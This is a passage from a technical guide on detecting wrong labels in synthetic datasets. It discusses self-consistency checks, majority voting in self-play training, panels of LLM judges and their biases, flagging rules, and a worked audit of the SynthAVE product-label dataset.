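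Little of this was random noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran each of 200 instances five times, an average of 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common verdict. A pipeline's rate of same-model disagreement therefore depends heavily on how the model is asked to check its labels, and two pipelines with equally good labels could have very different rates.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then used MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of clinical cases on which physicians had confirmed errors by language models. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they measured how often the model reproduced the known mistakes. More consistent models reproduced more of them, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. The regression coefficient was 1.12, so an increase of 0.2 in consistency goes with about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. They call this a "consistency dilemma"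 because consistency is useful for running a pipeline, but more consistent models are more prone to mistakes.

In these data, the association holds only between models. When the regression compares concepts within the same model, the coefficient drops to 0.15 with a standard error of 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero. A same-model label check uses only one model, and within a model, higher consistency predicted neither more nor less trouble with a concept.

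The comparison between models rests on very few cases, because the 440 pairs come from at most ten models. Any other difference among those models could produce the same pattern. Standard errors that account for the grouping of pairs by model give a p-value of 0.036, but such standard errors tend to be too small with so few models.

The association is also much weaker without one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete rationale and then assesses it. Incomplete answers are common among the clinical mistakes too, such as triage advice that is broadly right but omits a safety warning. The link may therefore reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers more than general consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that the study is observational and that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve.

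The study provides no good evidence that making a model more consistent would make its labels worse. But it also doesn't support choosing a generator for its self-consistency, or treating a low rate of same-model disagreement as a sign of clean labels.

### How often agreement means a correct answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured the link between agreement and correctness item by item. It used 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family of models, which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected as an assignment. Each participant asked a model every assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

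In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, self-consistency correlated positively with the majority answer being correct, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on AIME than on GPQA for each model and prompt. One likely reason is that wrong answers on AIME can spread over a thousand numbers, while wrong answers on GPQA often coincide by chance because there are only four options.

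The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement on GPQA and the lowest correlation. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its attempts gave the same answer, and the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time.

These figures also show how a label check would perform if a pipeline used the majority answer as the label and flagged every question where fewer than 80% of attempts agreed. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are derived from Ding's rounded figures for GPQA.

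| Model and prompt | Majority answer wrong | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Precision of flags | Recall of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% | 29% |

With GPT-4.1, the check would miss about 71% of the wrong labels. Its precision is 65%, only 13 points above the 52% expected from flagging labels at random. The mini model, asked to reason step by step, answered more accurately and gave a more useful signal.

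Some of the agreement did not depend on the content of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and asked again. The mini model's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose the option in position D about 15% of the time, against an expected 25%. A pipeline that repeats a question 50 times with the options in the same order will count this position bias as agreement. Shuffling the options for each attempt adds no model calls and should expose many of these cases.

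Rewording the prompt may help less. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who had that question.

Asking the model about its confidence was no clear improvement either. Ding used the mini model to compare self-consistency with two alternatives on 50 GPQA questions. One was the probability the model gave to "True" when shown its own most common answer, which amounts to verification. The other was the confidence the model stated as a number. Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.19 for the "True" probability and 0.21 for stated confidence. With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance.

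The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, and the study did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering. The 48% figure should not be applied to current models, which get many more hard science questions right. Ding also notes that both benchmarks have short, fixed answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended text or code. Ding adds that the participants did not log the exact model versions and may have shared code, and that some GPQA answer keys appear to be wrong or ambiguous, which would make the models look worse than they are.

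Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a logged version of each model. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did but was no more accurate. In a small check on three Claude models, the most self-consistent model was also not the most accurate. Models from both providers shared some confident errors, so different models can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Majority labels in self-play training

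Majority labels matter most in self-play training, where a model writes questions, answers them and then learns from its own answers. These labels are hard to check because newly written questions have no reference answers. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using programs that each simulate a scene, such as a shell game or a billiard table, and render it as a video. Each program also records every event, so it can compute the correct answer to a question like "which cup hides the ball at the end?" The system trains on these computed labels, so majority voting could be tested against them.

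The comparison covers 7,420 question groups, each with eight attempts by a model with four or eight billion parameters. The majority answer was wrong in 52.5% of the groups. In 26.3% of all groups, the majority was wrong although at least one attempt was right, and in 14.8%, all eight attempts gave the same wrong option. Even a rule that flagged every group with any disagreement would therefore have missed 28% of the wrong majority labels.

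The larger model's majority was wrong 48.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the smaller model. All eight of its attempts also agreed on a wrong option less often, in 8.3% of its groups compared with 21.3% for the smaller model. The strict rule would have caught about 83% of the larger model's wrong labels and 62% of the smaller one's.

The computed labels are a strong reference. The models see only sampled frames of each video, so Zhu and colleagues recalculated every answer from those frames and discarded the answers that failed this check, which were fewer than 1%. However, the error rate is specific to this setting, because the models were small and the training favoured questions they got right about half the time.

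That preference for hard questions is common in self-play, and it can make the labels worse as training goes on. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer each question ten times. The question-writing copy gets the highest reward when half of the answers match the majority answer. A question enters the training data only if three to seven of the ten answers match, which removes easy questions and those whose answers are too scattered. This filter also removes questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but the remaining labels all come from divided votes.

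Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the majority labels with answers from GPT-4o. The labels' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A fixed version of the answering model got 59% of the first set correct but only 47% of the third, so the questions had become harder.

In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) saw a steeper decline over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reference answers from DeepSeek-R1. They also tried a different self-check. For each of the model's two most common answers, they told the model to assume that answer was wrong and solve the problem again. If the two new solutions agreed, their answer became the label. Otherwise, they dropped the question.

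| Round | R-Zero, majority label correct | AERO, majority label correct | AERO, label from re-solving correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 69% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | – | 43% | 61% |
| 5 | – | 35% | 51% |

Telling the model to distrust its answer helped considerably from the second round on, although some of the gain may come from dropping the questions where the two solutions differed. About half the labels were still wrong by the fifth round. In both studies, the reference answers came from another language model, which may make more mistakes as the questions get harder, so the true decline could be smaller than the one in the table.

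The decline isn't inevitable. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), agreement among attempts and label accuracy both rose over three rounds. That method also trains on some problems with known answers, and labels an existing pool of problems instead of writing ever harder ones. So the accuracy of majority labels depends on whether the model improves faster than its questions get harder.

### When the check is worth its cost

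A single relabelling pass requires one short answer per item, which often takes less compute than writing the item did. Whether the pass is worthwhile depends mainly on why the labels are wrong. Suppose a check catches 90% of slips and unrealised labels but only 5% of misconceptions, and wrongly flags 3% of correct labels. The table compares two sets of 10,000 items, each with 500 wrong labels.

| | Mostly slips and unrealised labels | Mostly misconceptions |
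|---|---|---|
| Slips and unrealised labels | 400 | 100 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 400 |
| Items flagged | 650 | 395 |
| Precision of flags | 56% | 28% |
| Recall of flags | 73% | 22% |
| Wrong labels left unflagged | 135 | 390 |

The set with fewer flags has almost three times as many wrong labels left after the check, so choosing the set with the lower disagreement rate would mean choosing the worse one.

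A same-model check works best in a pipeline that picks the label first and then asks for text to match, because any model that reads the text without the prompt can see many of the errors. The check is also useful when the generator writes a question and its answer key together without working through the solution. If the model is usually right on the subject, reviewers should start with stable disagreements like those in the medical pipeline, where the new answers all matched each other but differed from the key. The exception is a key that the generator took from a reliable source text, which may well be better than the model's own answer.

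The check adds little when the label is already a majority vote by the same model, because new attempts mostly repeat the old vote. It is also a poor choice for questions near the limit of the model's ability, where Zhu and colleagues found about half of the majority labels wrong. If a program can calculate the answer, running it uses less compute and is more reliable than any number of further attempts.

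When repeated sampling makes sense, the number of attempts need not be fixed. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the attempts reach a consensus. The rule used about 20 attempts per question on average instead of 50, and the majority answers had the same error rate.

A small trial can show whether the full check is worth running. The generator relabels a few hundred items, and an expert reviews the flagged ones along with a random sample of the rest. The check is working if most of the wrong labels are among the flagged items. If most are among the unflagged ones, the generator is repeating its own mistakes, and more attempts from it would add cost without finding them.

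## Setting up judges from other models

A generator's own checks miss its stable misconceptions, so finding them takes a model that doesn't share them. Using judges from other models takes more preparation than a same-model check. A developer has to write labelling rules, hide the generator's label, choose the judges, decide which answers they may give, collect their labels along with some measure of confidence, and set a rule for flagging examples.

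### Labelling rules

A judge can't ask what a guideline means, as a human annotator can, so its prompt has to include rules for borderline cases. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, faced this problem when they built C-SafeQA, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to risky questions in Chinese. They divided their safety policy into 269 specific risks and judged each response against the risk its question was written to test. Under their rules, a response is also unsafe if it translates, rewords or encodes harmful content without comment.

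One item shows why the rule on translation matters. The user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it faithfully. The response is unsafe under the rule, but YuFeng-XGuard, a specialised safety model running on its own standard template, labelled it safe. If the rules didn't cover translation, either label would be defensible, and a flag would reveal a gap in the rules rather than a label error.

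A one-line instruction is quick to write and cheap to run, but judges fill its gaps differently, so reviewers spend time on flags that come from different interpretations of the task. Detailed rules take expert time to write and make each call longer. Running several wordings of the same rules makes the result less dependent on one phrasing, but each wording adds another full set of calls.

### Hiding the label and the prompt

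Irrelevant information about an item can change a judge's answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries from the same language model, but the prompt attributed one of them to an older machine-learning method. Compared with a blind run, these attributions moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured, depending on the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores also make a judge less independent. In the psychology experiment that gave anchoring bias its name, people guessed that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

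The judge should not see the synthetic label, the generator's reasoning, or any instruction that named the intended label. It should still see everything a person would need to answer, such as the patient record behind a medical question. If the generator's prompt mixed the source text with the intended label, someone has to separate them, which is much easier if the pipeline stores them in different fields from the start.

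Hiding the label is harder when answers are free text, because another program or model has to decide whether the judge's answer matches the key and can get this wrong. Verification avoids the matching step, but judges can have a strong tendency to approve. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models whether pieces of feedback on students' programs were valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

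Experts who adjudicate flagged examples should also work blind. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites several experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), annotators reviewed an earlier judge's scores, and their labels made judges similar to that one look more accurate. The project therefore used those labels only for calibration and selection, and ran a separate blind study. Blind review is slower because the expert has to work out each label from scratch.

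### Choosing the judges

The most useful way to test a candidate judge is on a small set of items with adjudicated labels, including some wrong ones. A model's general reputation is a poor substitute. In the feedback study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share.

Specialised models take little compute to run, but they can miss whole types of item. Yang and colleagues tested seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 responses to disguised risky questions. The classifiers caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and wrongly rejected between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. On tasks that spelled out the harmful message in the first characters of successive lines, no classifier caught more than 27%. A trial set without such items would not have revealed this weakness.

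Developers can also replace one large judge with a panel. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge at up to a seventh of the cost. However, a panel produces more outputs to process, and if its models share mistakes, it has fewer *effective votes* (the number of independent judges that would carry as much information) than members. Fixing the selection rule in advance also helps, because it stops developers from picking, perhaps unconsciously, the judge whose answers suit them best. *Poli-Bias* chose its second judge from model families that it was not evaluating, using a rule set before any candidate had a score.

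### Judges related to the generator

A judge may favour text that resembles its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, examined what happens when a model trains on synthetic data and a relative of the data's generator then judges it. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
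- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

The *preference leakage score* measures how much each judge favours its own student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair.

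The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student. The table shows how this score changed when Li and colleagues varied the relationship between generator and judge.

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
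| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Much of the effect came from how the answers were written. When another model rewrote them to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

The experiment measures a preference between two texts, not how often a judge misses label errors. A judge that works out a multiple-choice answer without seeing the key does not compare two written answers, so it cannot prefer one for its style. The results matter more when judges rate open-ended quality or read the generator's rationale. For answer keys, the greater danger is that a judge related to the generator will make the same factual mistakes, and the experiment did not test this.

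Choosing judges from other families is still sensible because it is usually easy, but judges from different developers aren't necessarily independent. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero with both student models. Because the score only compares the two judges with each other, this could mean that neither favours its own student or that both have the same preferences.

### Allowing more than one answer

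If a judge has to pick one label, an ambiguous item can look like a label error. Suppose the rules allow both "complaint" and "suggestion" for the comment "It would be nice if the lectures started on time." The generator might choose "complaint" and a judge "suggestion". The check would then record a disagreement, even if both models would accept either label.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format *forced choice* and compares it with a *response set*, in which the rater selects every reasonable option. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets (yes, no, or both), but forced choice allows only two answers, so the rater can't record that both are reasonable. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, fixes this.

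A developer may select a different judge depending on whether validation forces one label per item or allows several reasonable ones. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that scored best under the usual forced-choice validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable labels.

A label check can let judges answer "more than one label fits" and ask them to list those labels, or let them answer "cannot be determined" when an item lacks necessary information. But judges differ in how readily they use such answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared human and model verdicts on a sample deliberately rich in borderline cases. The judges differed mainly in when they withheld a verdict, and in the 91 cases where both the human reviewer and Opus committed to one, they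 never took opposite sides.

How a developer counts undecided answers can also change the results considerably. Qwen3Guard, one of the classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested, can return an undecided verdict. When they counted these verdicts as safe, the classifier caught 45% of the unsafe responses and wrongly rejected 7% of the safe ones. When they counted them as unsafe, the figures rose to 60% and 15%. It is therefore better to keep undecided answers in their own category than to count them as votes for or against the synthetic label.

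A cluster of undecided labels can also reveal a type of item that the procedure handles badly. In the final C-SafeQA labels, 465 of 37,660 responses are "disputed". Of these, 365 come from two of the 21 techniques for disguising a question, both of which involve encoded text.

### Labels and confidence

The cheapest measure of confidence is the probability the judge assigns to each possible answer, if the provider makes it available. This works best when the answer is a single symbol, such as 0 or 1, but then the judge cannot reason before answering. Sampling the judge's answer repeatedly works with any model and allows reasoning, but ten attempts cost ten times as much.

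A single numerical rating is weaker evidence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The ratings changed with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale, so they often failed to separate good responses from bad ones.

Some judge outputs will be unusable. Jain and colleagues asked their judges to return structured data that repeated each piece of feedback alongside a verdict. They couldn't use 9.7% of the roughly 193,000 verdicts because fields were missing or the repeated text didn't match the original. Standardising the labels and accepting near matches reduced this to 3.5%. A missing vote is neither agreement nor dissent, so the flagging rule needs a way to handle it.

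### An ensemble on four human-labelled datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues combined most of these steps in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024, published at EMNLP 2025). The original labels came from people, so the paper's error rates are not estimates for synthetic data, but the checking procedure would be the same for synthetic labels.

Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark of factual consistency. Each example has a source text, a second text, and a label for whether the second is consistent with the source. The judges were GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each with four differently worded prompts that asked for 0 or 1. They averaged the probabilities from the eight combinations of model and prompt, took the more probable answer as the ensemble's label, and used its average probability as the confidence.

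Two of the paper's authors then acted as experts on the examples where the ensemble disagreed with the original label. They saw the examples in random order, without either label. They agreed on 76% at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. Most changes during discussion were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had noticed a discrepancy that the other had missed.

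The table shows the results. The last column is the share of wrong labels divided by the share of disagreements.

| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagreed | Label wrong | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, and about 46% of all disagreements exposed an error. Disagreements exposed errors more often when the ensemble was more confident. When it was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. Individual models showed the same general trend, more clearly for Llama 3 than for Mistral.

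The study couldn't measure recall because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the ensemble agreed with it. When both were wrong, the error stayed in the "gold" labels, so the true error rates in these samples may be higher than those in the table. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are far weaker than current models, so the precision of a modern ensemble could be quite different.

Larger ensembles found errors more reliably. This comparison is partly circular on TRUE, because the full ensemble had been used to find most of the known errors. But the trend also appeared on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, with crowdworkers' ratings serving as the suspect labels. Nahum and colleagues counted only differences of more than one point as disagreements, because a looser rule would have flagged over half the data.

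Labelling the 640 examples with the whole ensemble of judges cost roughly $19, at about $4.50 per prompt for GPT-4 and $0.15 per prompt for PaLM 2. Crowdworkers cost $572 for 1,200 annotations, and their agreement with one another was close to chance.

Nahum and colleagues also ran the ensemble on separate training examples from the same datasets. They either removed the examples where it confidently disagreed with the label or flipped their labels, then fine-tuned a small model. Both methods improved the model's results on the corrected test set by up to 4%, and they worked better as the confidence threshold rose. Flipping did better than removal at high thresholds, probably because it kept all the data. Removing or flipping the same number of randomly chosen examples brought no such improvement.

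They then scored nine models against the original and corrected labels. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third place to first. They ranked the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen consistent example above an inconsistent one. ROC AUC rose by 12–15% for the seven models used without fine-tuning. It fell from 0.84 to 0.80 for DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the original labels, which dropped from second place to eighth, presumably because it had learned some of the label errors.

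These gains somewhat favour models that resemble the ensemble. Experts approved every correction, but they only reviewed labels the ensemble had disputed. If the ensemble shared a mistake with the original label, a model that gave the right answer would still be marked wrong.

### Flagging rules

With several judges, a developer has to decide how much dissent justifies a flag. The table compares four common rules.

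| Rule | Flags an item when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any dissent | At least one judge differs from the label | Many false alarms, and more with each added judge |
| Majority | More than half of the judges differ | Misses errors that only a few judges notice |
| Confident dissent | The panel's confidence in another label passes a threshold | Needs confidence that tracks accuracy |
| Minority veto | A set number of judges, fewer than half, differ | Needs adjudicated items to set the number |

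If any judge's dissent is enough to flag an item, the number of items to review grows quickly. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples in a safety dataset, even within model families. If the generator labels items much as one of those models would, a single judge could flag a similar share, and each further judge would add more.

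Jain and colleagues compared voting rules on programming feedback. Each of 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, then assessed the feedback from all 14. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. For the five models that the researchers added to an existing dataset, this took an estimated 200 hours.

Of the invalid feedback, 74% was rejected by at least one of the 14 judges, but only 2% was rejected by all of them. No voting rule could catch the 26% that every judge missed. A majority vote caught 19%. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges rejected it caught 31%, and wrongly rejected only 4.5% of the valid feedback. Letting any single judge reject feedback could have wrongly rejected as much as 42% of the valid feedback.

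The study's best-known result concerns a different quantity, the *maximum error*, which the veto cut from 14.8% under majority voting to 2.8%, according to AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. For each of six models, Jain and colleagues compared the share of feedback that the panel accepted with the share that people had accepted. The maximum error is the largest gap among the six models. If people accept 93% of a model's feedback and the panel accepts 96%, the gap is three percentage points, regardless of which items the panel got wrong.

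The two figures also come from different versions of the data. The 14.8% is the majority rule's error before the repair of unusable outputs, when the rule in effect counted missing votes against the feedback. The 2.8% is the veto's error after the repair. The repair alone reduced the majority rule's error to 4.8%, and switching to the veto alone reduced the error to 4.4%. Either change therefore removes most of the error, and a fair comparison of the two rules uses the repaired data, where the errors are 4.8% and 2.8%.

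A low maximum error can hide many missed items, because misses and false alarms cancel out. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, which is close to the actual proportion, the four-judge veto would flag 23 of the invalid pieces and 42 of the valid ones. It would accept 93.5% of the feedback when 92.5% is valid, an error of one percentage point, despite missing 52 invalid pieces. Its recall for finding individual errors is 31%, and its precision is about 36%.

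The threshold of four also came from the human labels, so another task or panel would need its own. These judges saw the feedback they were assessing, and a panel that labels items blind may behave differently. The advice to try thresholds below a majority when judges rarely reject anything still applies to other tasks and panels.

Jain and colleagues have a better method than voting for estimating the share of bad items, as opposed to finding them. Let *g* be the share of valid items, *a* the share of valid items that a judge accepts, and *r* the share of invalid items that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*) of all items. You can estimate *a* and *r* from adjudicated items, then use the observed acceptance rate to solve for *g*. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges at once. When they had human labels for five models' feedback,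 the error on the sixth was 1.2%.

A single weak judge would not be enough. If *a* is 0.96 and *r* is 0.25, a change of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate of *g* by almost five points.

### Sending splits to another judge

A pipeline can put more effort into the items that divide its judges, instead of applying one fixed rule to every panel's answer. Yang and colleagues did this for the 37,660 responses in C-SafeQA. The responses came from four models and had no labels, so the procedure had to create labels rather than check existing ones.

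DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 independently labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label stood provisionally. Otherwise the response went to a fourth judge, Opus-4.8, whose label replaced theirs. Three safety experts then inspected a random sample from each group, giving more attention to the less certain groups.

| Initial judges | Provisional label | Share that experts inspected |
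|---|---|---|
| All agree | The shared label | 20% |
| Two against one | Opus-4.8's label | 40% |
| All differ | Opus-4.8's label | 80% |

The experts labelled the responses blind and compared their answers only afterwards. Their decision overruled the models on every response they inspected.

The fourth judge costs little because it runs only on disputed responses. But its label is final for the 60% of two-to-one splits that no expert saw, even if it matches the minority label. Keeping the majority label would avoid this, but could preserve a mistake that two judges share.

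Inspecting unanimous labels takes the most time, but it is the only part of the procedure that can find errors shared by all three judges. Suppose the judges agree on 90% of 10,000 responses, split two to one on 9% and all differ on 1%. The experts would inspect 1,800 unanimous cases, 360 two-to-one splits and 80 three-way splits.

Yang and colleagues do not report how often the experts overturned a unanimous label. In a similar audit of product labels in *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert overturned 3.0% of 400 labels on which the generator and a majority of the panel had agreed.

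## A worked case: 12,726 synthetic product labels and 21 judges

*SynthAVE* is a dataset of 12,726 synthetic products in Spanish, French, Italian and German, built by researchers at Amazon. It includes an expert decision on every disputed label and an audit of labels that nobody disputed, a combination most studies of label checks lack. Together, these can be used to estimate recall as well as precision.

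### Three labels for a product attribute

Each item consists of a product's text, one attribute and a value for that attribute. The label records whether the text supports the value. For a laptop stand whose title mentions aluminium construction and a silver finish, the colour "silver" is CORRECT, "black" is INCORRECT because the text contradicts it, and a weight of 1.2 kg is UNKNOWN because the title doesn't mention weight. These names describe the value rather than the quality of the label, so an item labelled INCORRECT has the right label if the text contradicts the value.

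The generation method comes from Negri, Martínez Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce*. It starts from a real product listing, picks a relevant attribute, such as the heel height of a shoe, and draws the label at random. Half the items are meant to be CORRECT and a quarter each INCORRECT and UNKNOWN. A language model then edits the text to fit:

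- For CORRECT, it rewrites every reference to the attribute to match a new value.
- For INCORRECT, it keeps the true value as the main one but slips in a single reference to a wrong one. A text about summer hiking shoes might add that they are not as warm as winter boots.
- For UNKNOWN, it removes every reference to the attribute.

Negri and colleagues had three annotators check each of 2,000 products. The annotators found that the attribute was handled consistently in 94.2% of the CORRECT items, 93.0% of the INCORRECT ones and 88.3% of the UNKNOWN ones. In *SynthAVE*, adjudication showed that 20.7% of the INCORRECT labels were wrong, compared with 2.7% of the CORRECT labels and 7.2% of the UNKNOWN ones. One possible reason is that a subtle hint often doesn't contradict anything, which leaves the value merely unsupported.

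### The panel and the expert

The panel used seven models from different developers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3. Each model ran with three prompts, which made 21 judges and 267,246 votes. The first prompt gave only basic instructions, the second added worked examples, and the third added step-by-step guidelines to both. The judges received the text, the attribute and the value, but not the label the generator was supposed to produce.

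The most common vote became the panel's label. With three labels to choose from, a label could win without a majority, and this happened on 172 products. If the panel's label matched the synthetic one, the researchers accepted it without review. If not, a domain expert decided.

The generator produced a few products without a usable label, and the researchers counted these as disputes. A program could have caught these without the judges, so including them may make the judges look slightly better than they were. The researchers also counted unreadable votes as UNKNOWN, which pushes the panel towards that label. About 80% of the panel's mistakes involved UNKNOWN, and the most common was choosing it for a value that the text contradicted.

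The researchers worried most about the opposite mistake, in which the panel accepts a value that the text doesn't support. For example, the panel accepted that a wall clock had no alarm, although the text didn't mention alarms. These errors were most common for details that product descriptions mention only loosely, such as the material of a handle.

### What the disputes contained

The totals in the paper imply that the generator and the panel disagreed on 1,416 labels. According to the expert's decisions, 946 synthetic labels were wrong, and the panel had the right label for 786 of these. On the other 160, the generator and the panel gave different wrong labels. The panel made 630 mistakes in all, so in the remaining 470 disputes it was wrong and the generator was right.

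| Whose label was right | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's | 786 | 55.5% |
| The generator's | 470 | 33.2% |
| Neither | 160 | 11.3% |
| Total | 1,416 | 100% |

Of the 1,416 flagged labels, 946 were wrong, a precision of 66.8%. If the researchers had replaced every flagged label with the panel's, only 55.5% of the replacements would have been right. The difference comes from 160 cases in which the panel correctly flagged an error but proposed another wrong label, and it matters when choosing whether to relabel flagged items or delete them.

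Automatic replacement would still have reduced the known errors from 946 to 630. About two thirds of that reduction comes from items originally labelled INCORRECT, whose accuracy rises from 79.3% to 88.7%. For items labelled UNKNOWN, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

Precision also varied by language. The rates for each language imply that about 75% of the flagged Italian labels were in fact wrong, but only 59% of the German ones. The Italian set had a higher share of wrong labels (8.1%, compared with 6.2%), and the panel disputed a smaller share of the correct Italian labels.

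### Estimating the errors that nobody disputed

The generator and the panel agreed on 11,310 labels. An expert audited 400 of these, 100 from each language. The panel had been unanimous on 100 of the 400, and at least one judge had dissented on each of the other 300. The expert overturned none of the unanimous labels and 12 of the other 300.

The overall overturn rate of 3.0% is a poor estimate for the whole set. Mixed items made up 75% of the audit but only about 59% of the undisputed labels, so the plain average gives them too much weight. The remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. If a group contains *N* undisputed labels and the expert finds *w* wrong ones in a random sample of *n*, the group contains about *N* × *w*/*n* wrong labels. Let *M* be the sum of these estimates over all groups, and *D* the number of wrong labels among the disputes. Then:

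- recall of flags = *D*/(*D* + *M*)
- original error rate = (*D* + *M*)/total number of labels

If the expert reviews only a sample of the disputes, the same method gives an estimate of *D*.

The groups can be based on the judges' confidence even if that confidence is badly calibrated, because it only determines the boundaries between groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that random sampling within each group and weighting by group size make the estimate valid.

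The panel was unanimous on 4,612 products, which leaves 6,698 mixed ones among the undisputed labels.

| Undisputed labels | Number | Audited | Overturned | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panel | 4,612 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed panel | 6,698 | 300 | 12 | 268 |
| Total | 11,310 | 400 | 12 | 268 |

The panel therefore missed about 268 wrong labels. That is 2.37% of the undisputed labels and 2.1% of the whole dataset, which matches the residual error that *SynthAVE* reports. Adding the 946 known errors gives 1,214 wrong labels, so the original error rate was about 9.5% rather than 7.4%, and the panel's recall was about 78%.

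This calculation assumes that every unanimous panel agreed with the generator, but some may have successfully disputed its label. In the most extreme case, where all 786 successful disputes were unanimous, the estimate would rise to 299 missed errors and recall would fall to 76%, so the assumption makes little difference.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Chance matters more, because the whole estimate is based on 12 overturned labels. For a group of *N* labels, if a sample of *n* has a share *p* of wrong labels, the standard error of the group's estimate is *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)). For the mixed group this is about 74 labels. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 123 to 413 missed errors.

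That interval understates the uncertainty about the unanimous group. The sample contained no errors, so *p* and the standard error are both zero, which amounts to assuming that all 4,612 labels are right. But a sample of 100 could easily contain no errors if 1% of the group's labels were wrong. Even if 3% were wrong, or about 138 labels, this would happen about one time in twenty.

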